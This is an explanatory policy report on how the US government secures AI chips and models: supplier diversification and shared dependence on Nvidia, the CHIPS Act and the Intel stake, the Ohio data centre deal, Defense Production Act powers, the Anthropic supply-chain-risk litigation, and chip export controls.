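Officials can judge an offer, test a model or plan a move to another supplier without being able to design a chip. The Energy Department's laboratories have employed people with these skills for decades, which helped them buy from Intel, IBM, Nvidia and AMD in turn. Toh and Mullins want the Pentagon to rebuild similar expertise, especially in managing its own data, while continuing to buy commercial technology. They accept that this would be slower and more expensive at first.

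### Do eight suppliers reduce dependence?

Michael wants to reduce dependence by using more suppliers. He has described a "whoa moment" when defence leaders realised how much they relied on Anthropic, according to the headline of Ma (2026), *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also supports the May agreements. She told DefenseScoop that staff who can compare several models will learn faster where each one goes wrong.

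Most of the eight companies, however, depend on Nvidia's hardware. Microsoft, Oracle, OpenAI and SpaceX rely mainly on its GPUs, though some also use AMD's chips or their own. Nvidia has invested in Reflection. Amazon designs its own accelerators, but the 100,000 it plans to install for federal work are Nvidia's. Google is the clearest exception, since it trains and runs its Gemini models mostly on its own TPUs, but it also offers a version of Gemini on Nvidia's Blackwell servers for customers who need an isolated system.

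A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose each model supplier has a probability p of becoming unavailable in a given year, independently of the others, and their shared hardware supply has a probability c of failing. The chance that an agency with n suppliers loses them all is:

c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

With invented values of 10% for p and 2% for c, the risk is 11.8% with one supplier, about 3% with two, and just over 2% with eight. Once an agency has two suppliers, the shared hardware accounts for most of the remaining risk. Other values could change that, but adding suppliers can never bring the risk below c.

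The suppliers are also linked financially, so serious trouble at Nvidia could hurt several of the eight at once. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI and xAI as well as Reflection. According to Smith, the guarantee it was negotiating for OpenAI's Ohio data centre would be worth roughly $250 billion and cover both the construction debt and the lease.

The calculation exaggerates in one respect, because the chips already in classified data centres would keep working if Nvidia stopped deliveries tomorrow, whereas a company that hosts its own model can cut off access at once. The May agreements are therefore a reasonable answer to the dispute that prompted them, in which one company would not accept the Pentagon's terms of use. They do much less about the supply of new computing power. After the Pentagon had signed all eight, its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, still called compute "a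 bottleneck", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute 'bottleneck' that could hinder AI proliferation*.

Even the benefit for models has been slow to arrive. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that the Pentagon was struggling to remove Anthropic's models from important systems, and that it was still unclear whether officials had found an adequate replacement.

To reduce its dependence on Nvidia, the Pentagon could require some of its classified capacity to use chips from AMD, Google or Amazon, as Lawrence Livermore did when it chose AMD for El Capitan. It would have to pay to adapt and test software on the new chips, and TSMC would still manufacture nearly all of them.

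## What does the government get when it funds or part-owns chip production?

The United States needs more advanced foundries of its own to depend less on TSMC. Since 2022 the government has tried to get them with grants, a defence contract, research money, loans and, most recently, a shareholding in Intel. It also owns the land under one of the largest planned AI data centres.

### The CHIPS Act grants

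Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022 to rebuild American chip manufacturing. Albon (2024), in *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply*, puts the act's funding at $52 billion and the US share of world chip production at 12%, down from around 37% in the 1990s. About $39 billion of that funding was for factories. The Commerce Department negotiated awards with individual companies, including up to $7.9 billion for Intel, $6.6 billion for TSMC's plants in Arizona and $4.7 billion for Samsung's in Texas.

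Commerce paid each grant in instalments as the company reached milestones, such as finishing a building or starting production. Recipients also agreed not to expand advanced chip production in China for ten years. Under Commerce's original rules, the government could share in a company's success without owning a stake, because a company with a grant above $150 million had to hand over part of any profits well above its forecasts, up to 75% of the grant.

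### Secure Enclave

In September 2024 the Pentagon announced Secure Enclave, a $3 billion programme funded by the CHIPS Act, and gave Intel the first order. Albon describes the aim as a complete production capability for advanced chips that meet military requirements. The money goes to improving Intel's commercial factories, and the Pentagon and the Commerce Department manage the programme together. Officials did not announce which chips Intel would make.

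They also disclosed little about how Intel would protect the work. The name suggests a guarded area inside an ordinary factory. An earlier Pentagon project with Intel, RAMP-C, aimed to show that the military could use the newest commercial processes securely without a closed plant of its own. That would be a change from the Trusted Foundry programme, which used accredited plants.

Intel's accounts offer a rough measure of progress. Under the shareholding deal of August 2025, the government receives one Intel share for every $20 it pays for Secure Enclave work. Intel had set aside 158.7 million shares for this and still held 143 million of them on 27 June 2026:

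158.7 million − 143 million = 15.7 million shares

15.7 million × $20 ≈ $0.31 billion

That is about a tenth of the $3.17 billion due, nearly two years after the award. Intel released 7 million shares in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace the remaining payments would take about five more years. But payments can lag behind the work, and they don't show whether Intel has delivered any chips.

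The technology behind Secure Enclave is further along. Intel (2026) reported in July that it had launched its first server processor made with 18A, its 2-nanometre-class process. It also said that an improved version of 18A had entered risk production, when a manufacturer makes early batches before committing to full volume. GlobalFoundries' trusted plants stop at 12 nanometres, so Secure Enclave would give the military access to much newer technology if it works as planned.

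### Research hubs and loans

The Pentagon received another $2 billion from the CHIPS Act for the Microelectronics Commons, a network of universities, small companies and research organisations. The network helps researchers turn laboratory designs into prototypes that a factory could produce in quantity. In 2023 the Pentagon chose eight regional hubs and gave them $238 million to start. The programme covers six subjects, including AI hardware, quantum technology and electronic warfare. Like DARPA's older shared-wafer service, it is meant for small teams that can rarely get a commercial factory to make a few copies of a design.

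The Office of Strategic Capital, which the Pentagon set up in December 2022, makes loans rather than grants. Its first loan programme offered a total of $984 million in equipment loans of $10 million to $150 million each. A company that makes chip materials or packaging machines could use a loan of that size, but it would cover only a small fraction of the cost of an advanced foundry. In July 2025 Congress gave the office $500 million to support up to $100 billion in loans and guarantees. The $500 million covers expected losses, since most borrowers should repay. Congress directed this money mainly at critical minerals, although related technologies can also qualify.

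### How Intel's grants became shares

Trump favoured taking shares in companies over giving them grants. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred shares in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, and Fortune (2025) described the talks with Intel as part of the same shift. On 22 August Trump announced that the government was taking a stake of about 10% in Intel. Price and Liedtke (2025) put the funds and pledges behind the stake at $11.1 billion, which seems to include about $2.2 billion Intel had already received. The remaining $8.87 billion came from two sources, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing to US regulators.

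| Source of the money | Amount | Shares | Price per share | When the government gets the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's main CHIPS Act grant | $5.695 billion | 274.6 million | $20.74 | When Intel receives the grant money |
| Secure Enclave | $3.175 billion | 158.7 million | $20.00 | In stages, as it pays for the work |
| Total | $8.870 billion | 433.3 million | $20.47 | |

Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, reports that Trump valued the shares at about $11 billion that day and said the United States had paid nothing for them. He was nearly right about the cash, because Commerce had already promised Intel the money. But Commerce also agreed to treat Intel's obligations under the main grant as discharged, as far as the law allowed, so the government gave up the right to withhold the $5.7 billion if Intel missed its milestones. The Secure Enclave conditions stayed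 in force.

The government has little say in how Intel is run. It has no seat on the board and must normally vote as the board recommends. It can vote freely on a few matters, including any proposal that would seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government or break the agreement. It could not sell its shares for the first year, and can now sell them only through offerings that banks market to many investors.

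Commerce also received warrants, which give it the right to buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at a fixed price of $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business drops below 51% within five years. If that happened, the warrants would be worth about $8.7 billion at the 6 November 2026 share price of $56.28, mostly at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. This gives Intel a strong reason to keep its factories but doesn't oblige it to make anything in particular there.

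### An odd incentive in the escrow terms

Intel placed the Secure Enclave shares in escrow, a holding account that releases them as the government pays. If some of the money remains unpaid when the programme ends, for whatever reason, the government gets half of the remaining shares for nothing and Intel cancels the other half. The government could therefore profit by not paying. Suppose N shares remain and the market price is P dollars. Its gain in each case is:

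If it pays in full: N × (P − 20)

If it pays nothing more: N × P ÷ 2

These are equal when P is $40. The government gains more by paying if P is higher, as it would have in November 2026, and more by letting the programme lapse if P is lower. Intel's shares were trading at about $25 when the two sides signed. Officials who want the chips would presumably pay anyway. Still, the clause is strange for a defence supply contract, because a fall in Intel's share price would give the government a financial reason to abandon the work.

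### What are the shares worth?

*The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) valued the government's Intel stake at about $61 billion on 22 June 2026, when the shares closed at a record $140.94, and at about $24 billion on 6 November. Both figures count all 433.3 million shares, including 143 million that were still in escrow in June. Without those, the holding was worth about $16.3 billion in November. The government had paid roughly $6 billion for the remaining shares, so its paper gain was about $10 billion.

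Much of the public's gain came from Intel's other shareholders. Intel's promise to hand over shares for $20 each becomes more expensive as the share price rises, so the company recorded a $13.6 billion loss on the escrowed shares in the first half of 2026. In the second quarter, it made an operating profit of $1.8 billion but reported a net loss of $11 billion. The loss on the escrowed shares involved no cash, but existing shareholders ended up with a smaller share of a more valuable business.

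Commerce has since made at least one similar deal in the chip industry. In December 2025 it provisionally agreed to put up to $150 million of CHIPS Act money into xLight, a start-up developing lasers for EUV lithography, in exchange for shares.

### Did Intel have a choice?

On 7 August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Tan met Trump in the Oval Office four days later. That month David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to Intel's notes of the call. According to a summary for the directors, Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. The board's minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive "in their current form". The directors approved the deal two days later.

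These documents, which Stan takes from a WIRED report, emerged in a lawsuit by an Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner. The suit targets Tan and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, according to Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US*. Paisner argues that the board gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company under threat can still bargain over details. The judge was due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

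The government had unusual leverage here because Intel was weak and waiting for public money. TSMC and Nvidia were much stronger, so this episode is a poor guide to what officials could get from them. The episode may also make other companies warier of grants. Intel warned investors that other governments might now want to turn their grants into shares.

### The data centre on federal land in Ohio

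The government has a different kind of ownership in a gas power project at a former uranium enrichment site about 50 miles south of Columbus, Ohio. Japan promised to pay for the project under a 2025 trade agreement in return for lower US tariffs. SB Energy, part of the Japanese company SoftBank, runs the power plant for a fee and is developing the site's data centres. The two governments share the income from selling electricity until Japan has recovered its investment, after which the United States takes 90%.

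Control of the electricity gave Lutnick a say in which AI company could use the site. Smith reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had approached Lutnick about it, but OpenAI was in advanced talks. OpenAI had no investment-grade credit rating, so lenders wanted a company with stronger credit to back the project. Nvidia, which had already invested $30 billion in OpenAI, was then discussing its guarantee of roughly $250 billion.

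The talks ended in August with a signed deal and a much smaller guarantee. OpenAI took a 20-year lease, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*. Nvidia capped its guarantee at $105 billion, which covers the value of the buildings and not OpenAI's rent (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*). Such a guarantee normally compensates investors if a building is later worth less than an agreed amount. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) gives a looser figure of under $120 billion.

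In return, Nvidia became the campus's only chip supplier, according to *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales* (Hess, 2026). *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Nvidia also agreed to put $1.5 billion into SB Energy. Lilly and Hess say the campus is 8 gigawatts, while Kanchwala says 10. They may be counting different things, such as power for the computers alone and power for the whole site.

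The government gets income from the electricity and a huge amount of AI compute in the United States. The reported terms are commercial, and none gives defence agencies a claim on the chips. The exclusive supply deal also conflicts with the Pentagon's interest in having more than one source of accelerators. Four of the country's leading AI companies wanted the site, so officials had the leverage to ask for capacity to be reserved for emergencies.

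### A regulator with money at stake

Commerce now holds shares in Intel, helps to allocate power in Ohio and, through BIS, decides which chips Nvidia, AMD and Intel may export. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 the administration was requiring Nvidia and AMD to pay 15% of their revenue from chip sales in China in exchange for licences. The department may therefore find it harder to make a decision that protects security but lowers Intel's share price or the government's income.

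Officials don't keep these gains themselves, so their conflict of interest is milder than a private investor's, but they do take political credit for them. Trump told CNBC in July 2026 that "we" had made $60 billion or $70 billion on Intel, which was more than the gain even at the June peak. By November, the shares had lost 60% of their peak value. Because Trump had boasted about the investment, he had a reason to help it recover.

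Favouritism is harder to prove. Shapiro told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. If a chip designer chooses Intel's factories to please the White House, rivals lose work for reasons unrelated to their chips. Nvidia needed export licences from Commerce when it bought $5 billion of Intel shares at $23.28 each, in a deal that closed in December 2025. Nvidia also had commercial reasons to invest, since the two companies planned joint products. By November 2026 its stake was worth about $12 billion. Intel also sees a risk in being too close to Washington. It made 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States and warned that foreign subsidy rules could now restrict it.

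### Does part-ownership secure American chips?

In a statement that Intel published with the deal, Lutnick defended the stake as a way to strengthen national security and American dominance in AI. Intel was the only large American company making advanced chips in the United States, and its collapse would have left the country dependent on TSMC and Samsung. The government's money and public support probably made a collapse less likely.

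But a company can spend the cash on anything once the conditions are gone. Intel used money from its new investors, including the government, to help pay down $4.3 billion of debt in the third quarter of 2025, according to Manufacturing Dive. Paying down debt may have been a sensible way to keep Intel in business, but it did not add a production line.

Intel has recovered strongly since then, but it is hard to know how much the stake contributed. Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026) reports that data centre and AI revenue rose 78% in a year, and Tan pointed to strong demand for Intel's server processors. These are the ordinary processors used alongside accelerators, and the AI boom would have raised demand for them whoever owned Intel's shares.

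The foundry business matters more for security, because it could eventually make accelerators for other companies. Its revenue reached $6.7 billion in the third quarter, but nearly all of its revenue normally comes from Intel's own product divisions. In the second quarter outside customers paid it $293 million, about 5% of the total. That was up from $22 million a year earlier, but the foundry still made an operating loss of $2.1 billion. Intel was still trying to win large outside customers for 14A, the planned successor to its 18A process. Owning a tenth of the company doesn't let the government order it to build 14A factories.

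TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests that a grant can be enough to bring advanced chip production to the United States, since the US government owns no part of the company. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer of Blackwell chips made at the Arizona plant. The chips still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, so the plant did not yet offer a complete domestic supply. But TSMC had started making leading AI accelerators in the United States, which Intel's foundry had not done for any major outside designer.

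## Can the government force a chip maker to serve military needs?

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War, lets the president put national defence orders ahead of commercial ones. Owning a stake in Intel gives officials much less control, since it does not let them tell the company what to make or who should get it. Most of the act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again.

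Presidents have interpreted national defence broadly when using the Defense Production Act. Biden invoked it for clean energy and Trump for mining, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. In October 2026 Trump turned to it to raise petrol and diesel output, but experts in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* were sceptical of the plan. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a critical essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the Act has become a general-purpose tool of economic intervention. An order for military computers would be a far more traditional use than any of these.

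### The three working parts

The original Act had seven parts, called titles. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, Congress let four expire in 1953, including those that allowed the government to requisition property and to set prices and wages. Titles I, III and VII remain.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government prioritise orders and allocate supplies. An agency can attach a priority rating to an order, and the supplier must schedule it before unrated orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls on chips, also administers these rules for industry. Allocation goes further by letting the president direct how companies share out a scarce material, service or facility. To control a whole civilian market this way, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the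 government can't meet its needs otherwise without serious disruption. Officials have rarely used allocation since the Cold War, though in April 2020 they used it to keep masks and gloves in the country.

Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government offer loans, guarantees, grants or a promise to buy, so that companies will expand production of something the military needs. In March 2023 Biden used it to make $50 million available for circuit boards and advanced packaging, far less than the CHIPS Act's $39 billion for factories. The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* notes that Congress has also let businesses in certain foreign countries count as domestic sources for this aid. Canada, Britain and Australia qualify, but Taiwan does not.

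Title VII lets officials demand information from companies about what they make and can supply. It also lets competitors coordinate production under a voluntary agreement with the government, with some protection from antitrust law. The committee that reviews foreign investments, which approved the sale of IBM's chip plants, also gets its powers from Title VII.

Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times, but it lapsed in October and November 2025. A stopgap funding law set the present expiry date (Congressional Record, 2026), and a separate bill would extend the Act by five years. If the Act lapses again, the government loses the power to issue new priority ratings under it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four provisions that would survive, including voluntary agreements, foreign investment reviews, and a legal shield for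 companies that break a commercial contract to obey a government order.

### A rated order for 10,000 accelerators

If the Pentagon needed 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs quickly, it would probably order 139 racks of 72 GPUs from a company such as Dell, because Nvidia sells mostly through system builders. The order would carry a rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the supplier must follow the priority rules. Most defence orders get the ordinary rating, DO. The defence secretary or deputy secretary can approve a higher rating, DX, for the most urgent programmes, and DX orders go ahead of DO orders.

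Dell would have 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. It could not refuse on the grounds that commercial customers had ordered first, and it could not charge the Pentagon more than it charges those customers. It could refuse if the Pentagon would not meet its usual terms of sale. If Dell couldn't deliver by the date on the order, it would have to offer the earliest date it could meet. Wilfully breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a company of Dell's size, but the government can also ask a court to order compliance.

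Dell would then put the same rating on its own order to Nvidia, which would have to fill that order before Microsoft's or Meta's. Nvidia would put the rating on its orders to American suppliers for any parts it lacked. TSMC's subsidiary in Arizona would have to comply.

The rating has no legal force abroad, so it does not bind SK Hynix's memory plants in South Korea or TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which make most of Nvidia's chips and package even those made in Arizona. The Pentagon has voluntary arrangements with South Korea and other allies that let it ask their companies to put its orders first. As of 2025, it had none with Taiwan.

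For an order of this size, the gap hardly matters. Nvidia decides which customers get the chips already on their way from Taiwan, and 10,000 is a small number for it. Its data centre business took in $107.6 billion in 13 weeks:

$107.6 billion ÷ 91 days ≈ $1.18 billion a day

Ten thousand GPUs would cost $400 million at $40,000 each, or about eight hours of Nvidia's sales. At $208,000 each, the price implied by the estimate for the Naval Postgraduate School's rack, they would cost about $2.1 billion, or less than two days of sales. Nvidia could fill the order by making other customers wait a little longer.

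Being first in the queue helps the Pentagon little if it wants far more chips than Nvidia has coming from Taiwan, or if a blockade stops deliveries. Officials would then do better to place a rated order for cloud computing, since the priority rules cover services as well as goods. Amazon or Microsoft would have to give the Pentagon time on accelerators already running in the United States. This would make compulsory the kind of emergency access that Trump's AI Action Plan seeks through agreements, although a rating can't make an ordinary data centre suitable for classified work.

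### What the Act does not allow

The president can't use the Act to choose a company's executives. This limit came up in November 2026, when Pentagon leaders considered using the Act to pressure Nvidia's board, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*. A Pentagon official denied it.

Officials also can't use the Act to seize a factory, because Congress let that power expire. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 though no law authorised it, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. A little-used section of the Selective Service Act still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory military order.

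A rating also doesn't oblige a company to develop something new, because a supplier may reject an order for an item it doesn't sell. The Pentagon could therefore get Nvidia's standard accelerators early, but it would have to negotiate for a radiation-hardened version.

### The 2023 reporting rule

Biden used the Act's information powers for a new purpose in October 2023, when he issued an executive order on AI. He told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training a model with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. Any company with a cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second also had to report its location and total computing power. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in training, so the threshold for a cluster was:

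10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 H100s

A cluster of that size, running at 40% of its peak speed, would complete 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A company that used fewer chips for longer might have had to report its model but not its cluster.

Commerce began collecting information in early 2024, and in September BIS proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. Critics objected that Congress had meant these powers for checking what industry could produce, and that Biden was using them to supervise AI safety. Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before BIS had finalised the rule.

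The model threshold would have become outdated, because most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fall below it. The cluster threshold would probably have been more useful, since companies now plan sites many times larger than 100,000 H100s. Officials can still get some of the information the rule would have provided by looking at electricity applications and satellite images, but those don't show what a company is training.

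### Vendor control in NSPM-11

Trump has put more weight on contracts. In section 2(c) of NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security agencies, he told officials to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system the armed forces depend on, or make material changes to one without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording covers what a supplier can do as well as what it does, so a company that could switch off a model from its own offices would be a problem even if it had no intention of doing so.

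Section 3(b) requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" against the policy. Agencies can end a contract "for convenience", normally paying for work already done, or "for default", which treats the contractor as at fault and can leave it liable for the extra cost of a replacement. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for essential work, and must report each exception to two senior White House advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* connects the exceptions to the NSA, which was still using Anthropic's Mythos.

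The memorandum binds officials, so a company has to comply only once officials write the policy into its contract. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to do that (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that she was waiting to see what the requirement "looks like in a clause". Nand Mulchandani, a former CIA technology chief, thought everything would depend on how officials drafted each contract.

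### Firmware, drivers and licences

It is unclear whether the vendor-control clause covers chips. The clause protects "an AI system", which Trump did not define in the memorandum. His definition of the "AI technology stack" includes chips and accelerators, but it lists AI systems separately from hardware. However, a model stops working if its accelerators do, so an official could reasonably argue that anyone able to disable the chip can disable the system.

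Firmware is the low-level software that controls a chip. Nvidia's GPUs accept only firmware with Nvidia's cryptographic signature, which keeps out hackers but also prevents an agency from running its own. Nvidia can't force an update onto an isolated network, where government staff decide what to install, but it could stop supplying security fixes.

Drivers, which let the operating system and AI programs use the chip, create a similar dependence. Agencies need new versions more often because new models and tools may not run on old drivers. An agency can keep using a working version for years, but it will gradually fall behind commercial users.

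Software licences are the closest thing Nvidia has to an off switch. Its virtual GPU software, which divides one GPU among several users, slows down without a valid licence. That looks very much like the power to "degrade" a system. An agency can run the licence server on its own isolated network, but it still depends on Nvidia to renew any licence that expires.

Contract terms could remove most of these risks. An agency could ask for permanent licences, notice of every change, and a promise of security fixes for the life of the machine. It could also ask Nvidia to leave its source code with a third party, who would release it if support stopped. Nvidia would probably resist this last request, since the code is a major reason customers stay with its hardware.

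The threat to end contracts is less useful. Agencies get many of Nvidia's chips through Dell or a cloud company, and section 3(b) covers subcontractors that "provide services". It is doubtful whether a GPU inside another company's server counts as a service. An agency that cut off Nvidia would also have trouble running most of the models it has bought.

### Anthropic's refusal

The leading test of government coercion in AI involves Anthropic, which makes models, not chips. The Defense Department began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and Claude became the first commercial language model approved for classified networks. Anthropic relaxed its ordinary terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

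In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept the wording, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on the later appeal ruling. Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote in a public statement that the Pentagon had threatened both to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to make it drop the two limits. He called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

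The Pentagon did not use the Act, and it might have lost if it had. A rating obliges a company to sell what it already sells, and Anthropic could have argued that Claude without the limits was a different product. The government would presumably have answered that the software was the same and only the contract had changed.

Trump and Hegseth excluded Anthropic instead. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they designated the company a supply-chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Taken literally, the ban on contractors would have stopped Amazon and Google from renting Anthropic the accelerators it needs. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered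 staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Two designations and two rulings

A supply-chain risk designation restricts the use of a company's products in defence or federal systems on security grounds. Congress wrote the relevant laws largely to counter foreign sabotage and spying. Hegseth used two of these laws against Anthropic, which had to challenge the two actions in different courts.

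| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | Blocked the designation in March 2026 | Refused in April 2026 to pause it |
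| Main ruling | For Anthropic, August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She called the government's record of its reasons "slim".

The D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer to Hegseth. In April, it refused to pause the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war, MeriTalk reported. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao described the model as "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

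In September, Rao and Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk. Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

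The different wording of the two laws probably helped the Pentagon in Washington. It is hard to call an American company an adversary for wanting limits in a contract. "Any person" is much broader, and Anthropic clearly can change how its models behave.

### How strong is each side's case?

The government's best argument is about control. Anthropic trains Claude and releases new versions, and nobody outside the company can fully check what a new version will do. Hegseth did not want a supplier with its own views on military operations to have that influence. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials insisted they must be able to use defence software for "all lawful purposes".

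That is a good reason to buy from someone else, and the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement, as Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, which is very different from secretly tampering with a product. The government also let the NSA keep using an Anthropic model. That exception makes the risk look manageable, though it doesn't prove the risk was invented.

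On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also argues that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The 2018 law allows an agency to act before taking those steps when national security is urgent, so this second argument depends largely on whether the urgency was real. Anthropic had told the Pentagon about its limits well before Hegseth's deadline.

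The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are thin evidence. Granting one wouldn't by itself lift the designation, so the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude in the meantime.

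Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense that even after a final win for Anthropic, the administration could cite NSPM-11 and try again to cancel the company's contracts. Tillipman thought this unlikely to succeed in court.

### Could the Pentagon do the same to Nvidia?

The 2018 law covers hardware as well as software. If the September ruling stands, a defence secretary could make a similar case against a chip maker, on the grounds that it controls the firmware and drivers its chips depend on. Jones (2026), in *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*, reports that a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google is uneasy about the ruling.

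A designation is a credible threat only if the Pentagon can manage without the supplier. The Pentagon had several alternatives to Claude but still missed its own 180-day deadline for replacing it, which expired on 2 September. Eight days later, its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. Replacing Nvidia would take far longer, because most of those models run on Nvidia's GPUs.

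The Defense Production Act is better suited to a dispute with a chip maker. The Pentagon wants Nvidia's standard product sooner, and a rated order is a legal way to get it. But such an order would not settle a dispute over firmware, licences or future support terms. The Pentagon would have to negotiate those with a company that does only a small part of its business with the government.

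## Why do security officials and chip makers clash over sales abroad?

Security officials fear that selling Nvidia's best chips to China will help the Chinese armed forces, while chip makers want to sell to one of the world's largest markets. US officials can block those sales, though they can't easily dictate Nvidia's firmware or support terms. Since October 2022 the government has tightened the export rules, loosened them and tightened them again.

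### How a chip comes under export control

Whether a company needs a licence from BIS to export a chip depends on how powerful the chip is, where it is going and who will use it.

BIS measures power with a score called total processing performance. It multiplies the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

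1,979 × 8 = 15,832

A chip that scores 4,800 or more generally needs a licence for China. BIS also controls some lower-scoring chips with high performance per unit of area. Otherwise a buyer could get round the limit by linking many small chips together.

The strictest rules apply to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS also considers where the buyer's parent company is based, so it treats a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore as Chinese.

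Some restrictions apply only to particular buyers. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies, universities and other organisations that it considers a security risk, and exporters need a licence to send them even fairly ordinary American technology. Separate rules cover military users.

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a shipment to China may never pass through the United States. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still claims authority over such shipments under the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers foreign-made goods if they are produced with certain American technology, software or equipment, and practically every advanced foundry uses some of these.

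### How four departments review a licence

A 1995 executive order by President Clinton lets the Defense, State and Energy departments review any licence application that Commerce receives. They normally have 30 days to recommend approving it, approving it with conditions or refusing it. The Pentagon's reviewers work for the Defense Technology Security Administration and consider what a foreign military could do with the product.

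If the departments disagree, the application can go through four further stages:

1. An operating committee of officials from the four departments discusses it. The chair, who comes from Commerce, makes the decision and doesn't have to follow the majority.
2. A department that objects has five days to appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, which decides by majority vote.
3. The next appeal goes to a board of cabinet secretaries, which also votes.
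4. The last appeal goes to the president.

The Pentagon can delay an export licence but cannot veto it, because Commerce can overrule it at the first stage and the other departments can outvote it at the next two. Each appeal needs a more senior Pentagon official to take up the case.

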